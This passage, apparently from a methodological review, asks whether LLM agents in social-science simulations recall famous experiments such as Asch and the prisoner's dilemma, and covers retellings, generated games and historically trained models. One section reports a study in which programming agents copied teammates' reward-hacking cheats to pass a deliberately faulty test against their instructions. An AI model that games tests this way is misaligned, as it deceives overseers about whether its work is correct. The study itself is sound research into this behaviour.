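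Dong and colleagues compared retellings with one another, not with the textbook wording, so none of this measures recall directly. A study of recall also needs to compare familiar and unfamiliar versions, preferably in a way that separates the experiment's name from its content.

### Naming the experiment and replacing its content

PsyAgentBench, a benchmark from August 2026, makes that comparison for classic psychology experiments. In half the conditions, the prompt names the experiment, for example by telling the agent that it is taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. In the other half, the prompt presents the same task as routine work. The content is either the textbook version or an invented one with a matching structure. Each agent has either no persona, an agreeable one ("values group harmony highly") or a disagreeable one. The published data cover 41,904 trials.

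The developers completed five experiments, testing conformity on three models and the other four effects only on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The table shows gpt-oss-120B's results without a persona for four of the five experiments. Zero means no effect, and the last column gives approximate human results.

| Effect | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented | People |
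|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Anchoring | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, participants judge which of several lines matches another in length, after hearing a group of actors unanimously give a wrong answer. The invented version uses strings of symbols instead of lines. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model followed the group in 83.3 percent of trials of the textbook version, often after stating the correct answer.

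The zero conformity result is the more informative of the two for sandboxes. The model was given the full textbook task, including the lines and the unanimous wrong answers, and the experiment is one of the best known in psychology. If familiar content were enough to trigger the remembered result, the model should have conformed at least some of the time. Either it didn't recognise the unnamed task or recognition made no difference, and the experiment doesn't show which.

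The 83.3 percent is harder to interpret because naming an experiment may work as an instruction. An agent told it is in a conformity experiment might infer that it should conform, which requires knowing what "conformity" means but not remembering Asch. The rate also doesn't match human behavior, since only about 37 percent of people's answers go along with the group and their most common answer is the correct one. The model seems to have acted out the effect the experiment is famous for instead of reproducing human data. Mislabeling the task would help separate these explanations. If an agent still conforms when the prompt calls the same task an anchoring experiment, the word "conformity" can't be the reason. The developers suggested this test but had not run it.

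Llama 3.3 70B provides the best evidence for recall of a particular experiment. It almost never conformed without a persona, even when the prompt named Asch. With the name and an agreeable persona, it conformed in 46.2 percent of textbook trials but only 3.8 percent of trials with invented content. If the name and persona had only acted as an instruction to conform, they should have worked in both versions. The difference apparently came from the lines in the textbook trials, as recall of Asch's experiment predicts.

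For gpt-oss-120B with the same persona, conformity fell only from 96.7 to 85.8 percent, which the developers take as a sign of a more general mechanism. But without the persona, new content more than halved conformity in this model too, from 83.3 to 39.2 percent. The persona may have pushed conformity so high that changing the content had little effect.

The framing experiment produced the opposite pattern. In the textbook version, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble in a disease outbreak. They prefer certainty when the options are described as lives saved and the gamble when the same options are described as lives lost. In gpt-oss-120B, the effect appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and it was larger with an invented story (0.79) than with the textbook story (0.62). An agent repeating the textbook numbers should have shown a larger effect with the textbook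 story, so this result counts against that kind of recall. The model could still have learned that gains and losses should produce different choices in such an experiment, and applied that more abstract lesson to the new story. Each version used only one scenario, though, so the difference may come from the particular stories used.

Anchoring is the tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. The model ignored the number when it knew the true answer and copied it almost exactly when the question was about an invented quantity. Inventing the quantity changed the problem as well as its appearance. The model had nothing else to base an estimate on, so using the number was arguably sensible.

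The sunk cost effect, continuing with a failing project because of money already spent, never appeared to any meaningful degree, which isn't surprising because the prompt said that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. The remaining experiment tested favouritism towards one's own group when the groups are meaningless, and the model often refused to take part. Without a persona, naming the study raised refusals from 14.4 to 23.8 percent for the textbook groups but lowered them from 19.4 to 10.0 percent for invented ones. Favouritism scores cover only the trials where the model agreed to answer, so a difference between the versions could come from which trials it refused. A researcher comparing a retold game with the original should likewise report refusals separately for each.

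PsyAgentBench tested single agents, with scripted peers where the experiment needed them, so it can't show how these effects spread through a group. It does avoid the problem with the PIMMUR reruns, which changed several features at once. Comparing only the named textbook version of Asch with the unnamed invented one might have led researchers to attribute the entire fall in conformity to the new content.

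### Separating the disguise from meaningless changes

Agents also change their behaviour in response to edits unrelated to any experiment. Bin Tareaf tested two kinds of change in SILICA, the set of games that includes the naming game discussed earlier. Presenting the same information in another form, for example by turning a table of past rounds into prose, shifted behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content or set-up, such as the agents' personas or the length of their memory, did so in 56 of 111.

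Most changes of form had no detectable effect, but a few had very large ones. Swapping the order of the two prisoner's dilemma actions in the prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. Presenting a persona as a table instead of a sentence reduced the share of Phi-3 groups that formed a convention from 90 percent to zero. A researcher who retold the game and happened to list the actions in a new order could easily have attributed a 58-point change to the model no longer recalling a memorized script.

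Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found the same problem in larger commercial models. They wrote one persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, in three formats: plain prose, a bulleted description and a table. When two GPT-5.2 agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted persona than with the prose one. The gap between persona formats was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, around 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds made little difference. Researchers therefore can't estimate this background sensitivity from another model or another kind of edit.

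Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that it substantially shifted cooperation in five widely used commercial models, by amounts that depended on the language of the prompt. This is a good reason to keep the exact original numbers, as the formal definition requires, rather than turn 5 points into 5,000 dollars to suit the story.

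Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should claim no more from a simulation than their robustness checks support. For a retelling, the obvious check is to test placebo versions, which keep the textbook story but reorder the sentences, change the layout or replace words with synonyms. Suppose agents defect 90 percent of the time with the original prompt, and an average of 80 percent with ten placebo versions and 55 percent with ten new stories. The new stories lowered defection by 35 points, but the placebo versions lowered it by 10, which leaves 25 points for the change of story.

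The averages aren't enough if results vary a lot between versions. If defection in the placebo versions ranged from 50 to 95 percent, a single new story at 55 percent would be unremarkable. Running the same story more times doesn't solve this, because the relevant sample size for a claim about retelling is the number of stories.

### What a retelling can't remove

Retelling a scenario changes its wording but leaves its payoff structure recognisable. Cobben and colleagues asked two people to sort 30 of their stories into the six games from the text without the payoff numbers, and the two agreed on 26. Frontier models can presumably do this too. The familiar payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 make the game even easier to recognise. Changing them while keeping their order would make it less recognisable, but the retelling would no longer be payoff-equivalent, and a change in behaviour might be a reasonable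 response to the new numbers.

It is therefore worth running the recognition probe on each retold prompt. If the model still names the prisoner's dilemma, unchanged behaviour is little help in telling whether it relies on recall. If the model no longer names the game but behaves the same way, there is better evidence that it is reasoning from the payoffs, though a general habit of cooperating or defecting would produce the same result.

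A new story also brings its own associations. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same stages and the same four kinds of action, presented as a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a murder mystery. Agents talked to people most in the outbreak, read documents most in the computer fault and ran tests most in the murder mystery. For these three kinds of action, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the agent's persona did.

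In the outbreak and the murder mystery, taking the favoured action more often went with lower success in two of the three models, so the agents weren't adapting sensibly to each setting. They seem to have recalled what people usually do in such stories, rather than any experiment. Replacing Hardin's pasture with a hospital may therefore swap one script for another. It helps to use several stories with different associations, and to ask the model in a separate conversation what people would normally do in each setting. If the agents' choices follow those answers from story to story while the payoffs stay the same, the stories are probably causing the behaviour.

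A persona can also affect an agent differently when the story changes. Wang and colleagues found that descriptions tied to a concrete action, such as preferring to learn through conversation, carried over between stories much better than abstract traits did. Agents given abstract personalities may therefore behave differently after a retelling because they interpret those personalities differently.

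Finally, the retold version may be harder to understand. Two technicians with interfering filters are more confusing than two players with a payoff table, and an agent that misreads the payoffs may choose more or less at random. Its defection rate would then drift towards 50 percent, and researchers could mistake this for the loss of a remembered script. In PsyAgentBench, the Llama models had error rates of up to 10 percent on the invented symbol task even without peers to mislead them. That is too little to explain Llama 3.3 70B's 42-point fall in conformity, but it would matter for a smaller effect.

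Researchers can check for this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, what each player receives in each of the four combinations. They should also ask about the original, since a model may recall the textbook payoffs without using the table in the prompt. If the model answers correctly only for the original, researchers should rewrite the retold story before comparing the choices.

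## Using new games, unpublished experiments and models that have not read the texts

Barrie and Törnberg expect disguising a known game to fail, because a good model can recognise a retold prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs. They suggest inventing a game that the model has definitely never seen, but point out that such a game would have no published human results. The researcher would then have to show both that the game is worth studying as a model of human behaviour and that agents play it the way people do. They conclude that leakage looks intractable without strict control over the training data.

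That conclusion now looks too pessimistic. Researchers have generated thousands of new games and paid people to play them, tested models on unpublished results, and trained models on text written before anyone had described the prisoner's dilemma. These methods all prevent the model from recalling the answer, rather than disguising a familiar experiment, but they also have drawbacks.

### Generated games

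*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate two-player card games with betting. Players can't see each other's cards, and whatever one wins the other loses. The program randomly draws the deck, the number of cards in a hand, the order of the phases and special rules such as auctions, swaps and peeks. It then assembles a rulebook from ready-made descriptions of the parts. Many random draws make poor games, so the researchers rejected any in which, for example, one seat won more than 65 percent of the decided deals under random play. They kept 2,000 of 12,351 draws and chose 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

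One of these games uses eight cards, the 10, jack, queen and king in two suits. Each player holds three. After a round of betting, each may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50 percent risk of paying a chip, and then both draw another card. Each final hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king. A model's training data may include a lot about poker, but it can't include the solution to this game.

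Shadarevian and colleagues rate each game on five scales, which they calculate by simulating simple strategies:

- how many different situations a player can face
- how much the best action depends on what happens later
- how much it depends on who the opponent is
- how much a player gains by planning around its own cards
- how much a small mistake costs

Twelve models then played 40,412 matches. The gap between the best model and the worst was 3.3 chips per game across all 50 games and 5.6 on the eight most complex.

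The comparison with perfect play is more useful for a study of recall. The researchers could calculate an equilibrium for 27 of the games. Five frontier models broke even against equilibrium play, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose an action with no expected loss in 99.1 percent of its decisions. It must have worked out most of these actions from the rules, perhaps with the help of general knowledge about card games.

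In another experiment, three models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games, and other models played against those strategies. The prompt sometimes described the opponent's strategy. On five games, the researchers scored play from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with the description and 0.81 without it (sampling error can push scores slightly above 1), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 and 0.71. Both models were using information about an opponent that no training text could have described. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way, as you would expect from an agent that ignores its opponent, although the margins of error are wide.

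These games test much less than a social sandbox does. Each match is a single deal, no information carries over from earlier deals, and cooperation is impossible because the players' interests are directly opposed. The researchers also built six other games, including a market and a negotiation, and the models ranked in a similar order. However, they did not test groups or repeated play.

A model that can reason through a new game may still rely on memory in a familiar one. Good play in generated games therefore doesn't rule out recall in a textbook sandbox, so the researcher has to run the same agents in both.

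### Games with random payoffs

A simpler way to make a new game is to keep two players and two actions and draw the payoffs at random. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this with three open-weight models, which played repeatedly against an opponent that chose its actions with fixed probabilities. Their example prompt contains these payoffs, the model's first:

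| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 4.2, 6.5 | 4.4, 8.9 |
| Model plays B | 9.6, 3.8 | 7.9, 5.3 |

Each player does better by playing B whatever the other does, as with defection in the prisoner's dilemma. But the model earns more when both play B (7.9) than when both play A (4.2), so this game is not a dilemma. An agent that followed a remembered lesson about the value of mutual restraint would lose points.

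The models played badly. Sobotka and colleagues used each model's internal activations to estimate what it expected its opponent to do, then calculated the best reply to that expectation. This reply would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. Llama 3.1 70B got only about a third of the way from random to optimal play. The models also tended to favour particular action letters. The prompt asked for a single letter and no reasoning, which probably made their play worse, and today's strongest models would presumably do better.

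Agents can fail to respond to incentives without recalling anything. If an agent plays a textbook game well but plays a random game of the same size badly, memory may have helped it in the first. But payoffs such as 4.2 and 8.9 are also harder to compare than 3 and 5, so before crediting memory, the researcher should test the agent on the textbook game with similar decimal payoffs.

### Recruiting people to play a new game

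Manning and Horton (2025) collected the missing human baseline in *General Social Agents*. They started from a game in which two players each request an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who requests exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. They varied the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for earning it to define 883,320 games. In one of these, players choose a number between 5 and 14 and receive that number minus 2, and both get 10 more points if their numbers differ by exactly 6.

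Manning and Horton drew 1,500 of the games at random and recruited 4,500 people online, about three for each game. They then compared several ways of predicting what those people would choose. The best was a group of GPT-4o agents instructed to reason to various depths about the other player. Months earlier, the researchers had fitted the mix of instructions to results from the original game. The table shows how much more probability these agents gave to people's actual choices than other methods did.

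| Compared with | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra instructions | 1.54 |
| A standard model of people who reason only a few steps ahead | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Equal probability for every allowed number | 1.22 |

The first and last rows imply that GPT-4o without extra instructions predicted people's choices worse than equal probabilities did, giving those choices only about 0.79 times as much probability (1.22 ÷ 1.54), even after Manning and Horton mixed 20 percent random play into its predictions. So a model trained on a great deal of text about how people play games may still be a poor stand-in for them in a new one. Showing that such agents look human only where their training data included the human result would require testing GPT-4o on famous games with the same prompts.

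The human baseline was also fairly cheap, at about 3,300 dollars before any fees. Each participant received 50 cents, and 1 percent received a bonus averaging 23 dollars. In Manning and Horton's experiment, each person made one choice and never interacted with anyone. A baseline for a sandbox would cost much more, because a group of people would have to be online together for many rounds.

Barrie and Törnberg's worry about the human result is therefore mainly about money. Their other worry, that an invented game may be of little interest, is harder to answer. For example, nobody particularly needs to know what people do when their numbers must differ by 6. Manning and Horton respond by using random sampling to make a claim about the whole family of games, but the family is still artificial. Neither worry matters much for a study of AI agents, because the researcher can compare the agents'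 choices with the payoffs and doesn't need human participants.

### When a new game is an old one underneath

Nobody had published the 883,320 games, but some of them have familiar structures. Under one of the eleven bonus rules, both players earn the bonus if they choose the same number. This is a coordination game like the naming game, except that players also earn more for some numbers than for others. An agent that had learned "pick the obvious option and stick with it" could apply that lesson without having seen this version.

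Random payoffs can also reproduce a known game by chance. If there are no ties, each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 576 combinations for two players. Four of these, or one in 144, are prisoner's dilemmas, because either action can be the cooperative one for each player. Researchers can easily find and remove these games, but general lessons recalled from the texts are harder to exclude. In three-quarters of random games, at least one player has a dominant action, one that is better whatever the other player does, so an agent that remembers to look for dominant actions has much of what it needs to play well.

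Shadarevian and colleagues acknowledge that new games rule out memorising a solution but not the transfer of general strategic knowledge, which they want to measure. They also checked whether games more like Kuhn and Leduc poker, two small games that researchers have studied for years, separated strong models from weak ones more clearly. Similarity to those games made no difference once they had controlled for the five scales. This is some evidence that recall of those two games didn't produce the ranking, but general poker advice could still help in all 50 games.

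Whether transfer is a problem depends on the claim. If a researcher wants to know whether agents respond to incentives, the agents can use a general method from a textbook, as Horton and colleagues' better student does. If the claim is that agents developed a norm nobody taught them, a general lesson about norms is a serious rival explanation. Before running a new game, a researcher can write down the two or three known games it most resembles and the move each would suggest. The informative games are those in which these moves lose.

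### Results that nobody had published

Researchers can also use an ordinary experiment whose result first appeared after the model's training text ended, or was never published, so the model can't repeat it from memory.

In *AI Forecasting*, a 2024 working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used this test on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. They asked GPT-4 to answer as various participants would and compared its answers between conditions to predict each experiment's effects. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies.

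The *Nature* version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It reports that correlations remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's cutoff, and that leading open-weight models also did well. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. Correlations were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, but still comparable to those of expert forecasters.

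GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects, which can happen even when the correlation is high. If three treatments change opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 12, the correlation is perfect, even though every prediction is three times too large. Such a model can help choose the most promising treatment, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether a treatment is worth its price.

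The test on unpublished studies rules out memory of the particular result but not knowledge of earlier research, because a new experiment often applies an old idea. A model that has read many studies of framing may be able to predict the result of a new one. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, provides some evidence of this. Further training on 2.9 million responses from 210 past experiments improved the models' predictions for held-out studies. However, the models might have seen some of those studies in their original training, so the evidence would be stronger if the studies had come out after the training cutoff.

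### Predicting a result and producing it

Survey experiments like these involve no interaction. GPT-4 answered as one participant at a time, without seeing the other simulated participants' answers. In a sandbox, an agent's choice in round ten depends on what the others did in the first nine, and the researcher wants to know the outcome of that interaction.

A model can be good at predicting how a group will behave and bad at simulating it, or the reverse. It may correctly predict that contributions to a public good usually fall over time, while agents built on it contribute the same amount in every round because nothing in their prompts makes them use that information. The naming-game groups, for example, apparently didn't follow the "lock in" strategy that GPT-4.1 predicted. Accurate forecasts are therefore no evidence that a simulated group works like a human one, and a poor forecast doesn't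 show that the simulation is wrong.

A researcher who suspects recall can compare the model's forecast with how its agents play. Before running a sandbox, the researcher can show the model the full set-up in a separate conversation and ask how the group will end up. If the group does something else, the agents weren't simply acting out the forecast. A match could come from recall or from sensible play that the model could foresee.

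The closest equivalent to the work on survey experiments would use a finished but unpublished group experiment as the human baseline. The researcher would run the agents on a fixed model version with a known training cutoff, record the result, and only then look at the human data. This needs the cooperation of whoever ran the human experiment, and it works only once for each generation of models, since later models may be trained on the published paper.

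### Models trained only on old text

The strict control over training data that Barrie and Törnberg asked for now exists on a small scale. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a model about half that size with a cutoff in 1913. Both cutoffs are earlier than the prisoner's dilemma (1950), Hardin's article (1968) and the first ultimatum game experiment (1982).

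No published study seems to have had such models play social games with one another. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used talkie, one such model, but its subjects were 240 people who talked either to talkie or to GPT-5.5. Those who talked to talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral. This result doesn't indicate how talkie would play the prisoner's dilemma.

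An old training cutoff doesn't remove every relevant idea. The economist William Forster Lloyd described overgrazed common land in 1833, and Hardin drew on his account, so the training data of a model with a 1930 cutoff may well include the tragedy of the commons under another name. In 1755, Rousseau described hunters who must cooperate to catch a stag. The prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game are better choices because their payoffs and experimental results are more recent.

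Modern knowledge can also enter a model by accident. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, probably because some documents had wrong dates or introductions written later. After the initial training, they used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to train talkie to hold a conversation, but they also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to generate practice conversations. If Claude favored cooperative answers, talkie could have learned a modern tendency to cooperate without training on any game theory. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this influence by restricting the answers in their conversational training to words from the historical sources.

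The biggest practical problem is that these models are weak. When Levine and colleagues gave talkie examples of computer programs and asked for new ones, it wrote only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Yakura and colleagues kept their main task short partly because talkie is less coherent in long conversations. If an agent loses track of the payoffs by round six of a game, its later choices can't show whether recall matters.

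A first experiment could look like this:

1. Choose the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and describe it in the language of the period, for instance as two merchants setting prices.
2. Ask the model about the game, its inventors and its solution, to check for leaks.
3. Ask what each merchant earns in each of the four cases, and drop any model that can't answer.
4. Read off the probability the model gives to each action instead of asking it to write an explanation.
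5. Repeat the game with a comparable model that has read modern text.

The fourth step should suit these models. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only on historical text did best at representing the past when the test measured the probability they assigned to each answer. They fell well behind commercial models when they had to write their own answers.

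For the fifth step, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page on Hugging Face offers a modern counterpart to talkie with the same design, trained with the same amount of computation. If the modern model defected and talkie cooperated, something in the modern text would be responsible. That might not be game theory, because the web differs from old books in many other ways. Yakura and colleagues make the same point about such comparisons, noting that no available pair of models differs only in the training cutoff.

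A more precise test would be to train one copy of talkie on a few thousand modern passages about the prisoner's dilemma and another copy on the same amount of modern text about something else. If only the first copy started to defect, and kept defecting when defection no longer gave the higher payoff, that would be direct evidence of recall. This test would also be far cheaper than training a model from scratch on modern text without any game theory. The filter needed to remove the game theory would have to catch every film review and blog post that retells the prisoner's dilemma, and removing too much could leave the model worse at reasoning about other people.

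### Cheating in ordinary programming work

Researchers can also avoid games and watch agents do the kind of work that companies give them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that solve programming problems in teams. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In each problem, one of the tests the agent can see is wrong, so a correct program fails it. The instructions forbid writing code just to satisfy a test, and tell the agent to stop and explain if it can't complete the task. Agents can open a shared file with their teammates' code, which is usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

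Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7 percent of Luna agents cheated when they worked alone. In one experiment, Vaid planted the teammates' code and varied how many accepted cheats the file contained. The share of Luna agents that cheated rose from 44 percent with no accepted cheats in the file to 96 percent with one. The 44 percent is so high largely because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

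The design deals well with the simplest kind of recall, in which agents replay a fixed script. Agents received the same task and differed only in what the shared file contained, so a script can't explain why they behaved differently. In another experiment the cheat stayed the same, but copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when one added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Choosing what each agent sees also avoids a problem with real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents which found a message board full of exploits were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

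More flexible recall is harder to exclude. Vaid based the predictions on research showing that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval, and that research was presumably in the models' training data. The models seem unlikely to have been acting it out, because a faulty programming test looks nothing like the classic experiments. In their written reasoning, agents often gave the cheat's acceptance as their reason for copying it, which suggests that they took it as permission. But permission can't fully explain the copying, since most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". A simpler explanation is that the cheat gave them working code for a test that no honest program could pass.

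In a larger experiment, Vaid put one planted cheater into each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. This difference may not be due to contagion, because after the first round Vaid no longer controlled who had a cheating neighbour, and problems that were easier to cheat on would have produced both more cheaters and more cheating neighbours. Agents also cheated more after seeing only honest teammates fail: 14 percent cheated after seeing six failing teammates, and none did after seeing an empty file. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

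Ordinary work tasks can also be familiar to models. Vaid took the problems from ImpossibleBench, a published benchmark for measuring this kind of cheating, and some models may have read about it. Recognition would probably affect all conditions about equally, so it can't easily explain why the label mattered, but it could help explain differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It may follow rules better, but it may also have recognised a test of honesty. Newly written problems with the same kind of flaw would help separate these explanations.

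Realistic work also has no payoff table: the agents earned no points for accepted code and lost none for reporting a faulty test, so nobody can calculate what a purely strategic agent would have done. They may make tests pass out of a general habit, learned in training that rewarded passing tests. Researchers could test this by stating a reward for accepted code in some runs and a larger reward for reporting the fault in other runs, while keeping the teammates' code the same. If the agents still copied the cheat when reporting the fault earned a larger reward, the stated incentives would not explain their behaviour.

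## Sandboxes built on the commons and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Researchers who study how groups of agents fail mostly use two scenarios: a shared resource that the agents can ruin, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The literature on each describes both cooperation and collapse. Agents could reproduce either outcome from recall, so neither is much evidence by itself of how they would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

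### A month in GovSim

Commons sandboxes began with GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti and colleagues released in 2024. In one of its settings, the fishery introduced earlier, five agents running on the same model share a lake for up to 12 months. Each agent's rules specify that a ton of fish earns 1,000 dollars and that the agent wants to maximise its long-run income. They omit when the simulation ends, so the agents can't reason backwards from a known last month.

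Suppose the lake holds 100 tons at the start of a month. Each agent reviews its notes from earlier months and privately submits a catch. Four agents ask for 10 tons each and one, Luke, asks for 20. The program removes 60 tons, which leaves 40, and Luke earns twice as much as anyone else. A mayor then reads out every catch in a group chat, where the others might press Luke to take less. After the discussion, the remaining 40 tons double to 80. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently.

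The sustainable catch is always half the stock, because the remaining half doubles and restores it. With 80 tons in the lake, that is 40 tons, or 8 per agent. If the group agrees on 10 tons each, which was sustainable when the lake was full, the stock falls to 60 tons and then to 20. In the fourth month the agents ask for 50 tons when only 20 remain. They therefore have to recalculate the limit whenever the stock changes.

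GovSim has two other settings with the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds send flocks onto a pasture with 100 hectares of grass, and in the other, factory owners pollute a river as they produce goods.

### Which groups survived

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each setting. The table shows the share of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months. With the other models they tested, the resource never lasted that long in any setting.

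| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Half of the 16 models in the fishery results emptied the lake in the first month of every run. The agents don't talk until after the first harvest, so interaction can't have caused these collapses.

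Because the settings share their arithmetic, GovSim also works as a small test of whether retelling the same problem with a different story changes the outcome, and the story mattered a lot. GPT-4-turbo groups survived every time as fishers and never as shepherds. Claude 3 Opus, however, did best with the pasture, and the five models together did about as badly with the river (16 percent) as with the pasture (20 percent). If the agents were recalling Hardin, the pasture should have been the worst setting, because it is his own example. Piatti and colleagues suggest the simpler explanation that a fisher only has to track fish, while a shepherd has to track both sheep and grass.

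Five runs per setting are also less evidence than they seem. The researchers set the models to choose the most likely token at each step, so the runs were probably nearly identical.

### Removing the discussion and adding a sentence

Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion phase for the four models that had survived in more than 10 percent of runs, and the agents overused the resource by 22 percent. In most of the original conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable catch. They were evidently responding to what others said, which a fixed script can't explain. But accounts of real fisheries also describe people agreeing on limits, so the agents could have learned to do this from those accounts.

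Another change was to add universalization, the moral philosopher's question of what would happen if everybody acted the same way. GovSim gives the agents the answer rather than asking them the question, by adding a line to each agent's memory stating that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a given amount. Groups with this line lasted four months longer on average. In the fishery, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral and Claude 3 Haiku went from no surviving runs to five out of five.

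The line combines a moral thought with a number that the agents would otherwise have had to calculate. A researcher could test which one helped by giving some groups only the number and others only the moral thought.

### The reproduction study

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with eight of the original models, running each three times. The models that had sustained the fishery in the original study did so again, and the others failed again. Of the four newer models they also tested, DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fishery in every run and caught 119.4 tons per agent out of a possible 120, while the fishery collapsed within two months under GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen models.

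They then reversed the resource. Five agents share a house in which trash builds up, and each decides how much to remove, though removing trash lowers its own payoff. If too much accumulates, the house becomes unlivable. Eight of 11 models kept the house livable for all 12 months in every run, but only three had done the same with the lake. Curvo and colleagues call the two versions mathematically equivalent and suggest that the difference comes from loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

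A simpler explanation is that some models output large numbers whatever the scenario. Such a model would empty the lake and clean the house without weighing gains or losses. The new story also changed what the agents discussed. They talked about taking turns in the house scenario but never in the fishing one, which Curvo and colleagues attribute to how people usually share household chores.

Switching the prompts to Japanese had little effect on survival. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted 12 months, GPT-4o lasted 11 instead of 12, and GPT-4o-mini still collapsed in the first month. Curvo and colleagues conclude that language made no significant difference, but the catch per agent fell from 119 to 86 tons for DeepSeek-V3 and rose from 71 to 87 tons for GPT-4o. Researchers who compare versions of a commons game should therefore report how much the agents took as well as whether the resource lasted.

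The final experiments mixed models. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents took too much in the first month, then cut back after the others objected, and the group survived every time. When the other four agents were GPT-4-turbo, the group lasted only 3.7 months on average and caught 32 tons per agent. That is close to the worked example above, where a group that sticks to 10 tons each after one large catch lasts four months and catches 36 tons per agent. The GPT-4-turbo groups may have kept catching 10 tons each, the right amount for a full lake, whereas the DeepSeek-V3 agents reduced their catch when the stock was low.

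### Story, forecasting or incentives

The fish stock in a simulated lake could collapse because the agents were acting out Hardin's tragedy of the commons, because they failed to foresee the effect of their catches, or because each gained by taking more. For the models in GovSim, the evidence best supports poor forecasting.

Part of the evidence is how evenly the agents divided the fish. When GPT-4o-mini groups emptied the lake, every agent got exactly 20 tons. If they had all asked for more than that, the program would have handed out the fish at random and the shares would have differed, so each agent apparently asked for a fifth of the lake. Llama 2 70B groups did the same in the original study. These agents seem to have divided the whole stock fairly when they should have divided only half of it. Hardin's herdsmen, by contrast, each add one more animal for private gain. With the extra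 line about everyone's catch, GPT-4o-mini agents took 10 tons each every month.

GPT-4o made the opposite mistake. Its groups always survived in the fishery but caught only 71 tons per agent. When the extra line gave them the limit, they caught 117 tons. GPT-4o had probably been unsure of the limit and left a margin. If it had been following a remembered lesson that fishing less is good, it would have had no reason to raise its catch by more than 60 percent.

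Piatti and colleagues also tested forecasting directly, with 150 problems for each of four skills. Scores on these tests explained between 69 and 92 percent of the variation in survival time between models. Stronger models tend to do better at everything, which weakens this evidence. In the test with the highest figure, a single agent had to decide how much to take, which is nearly the same task as the sandbox.

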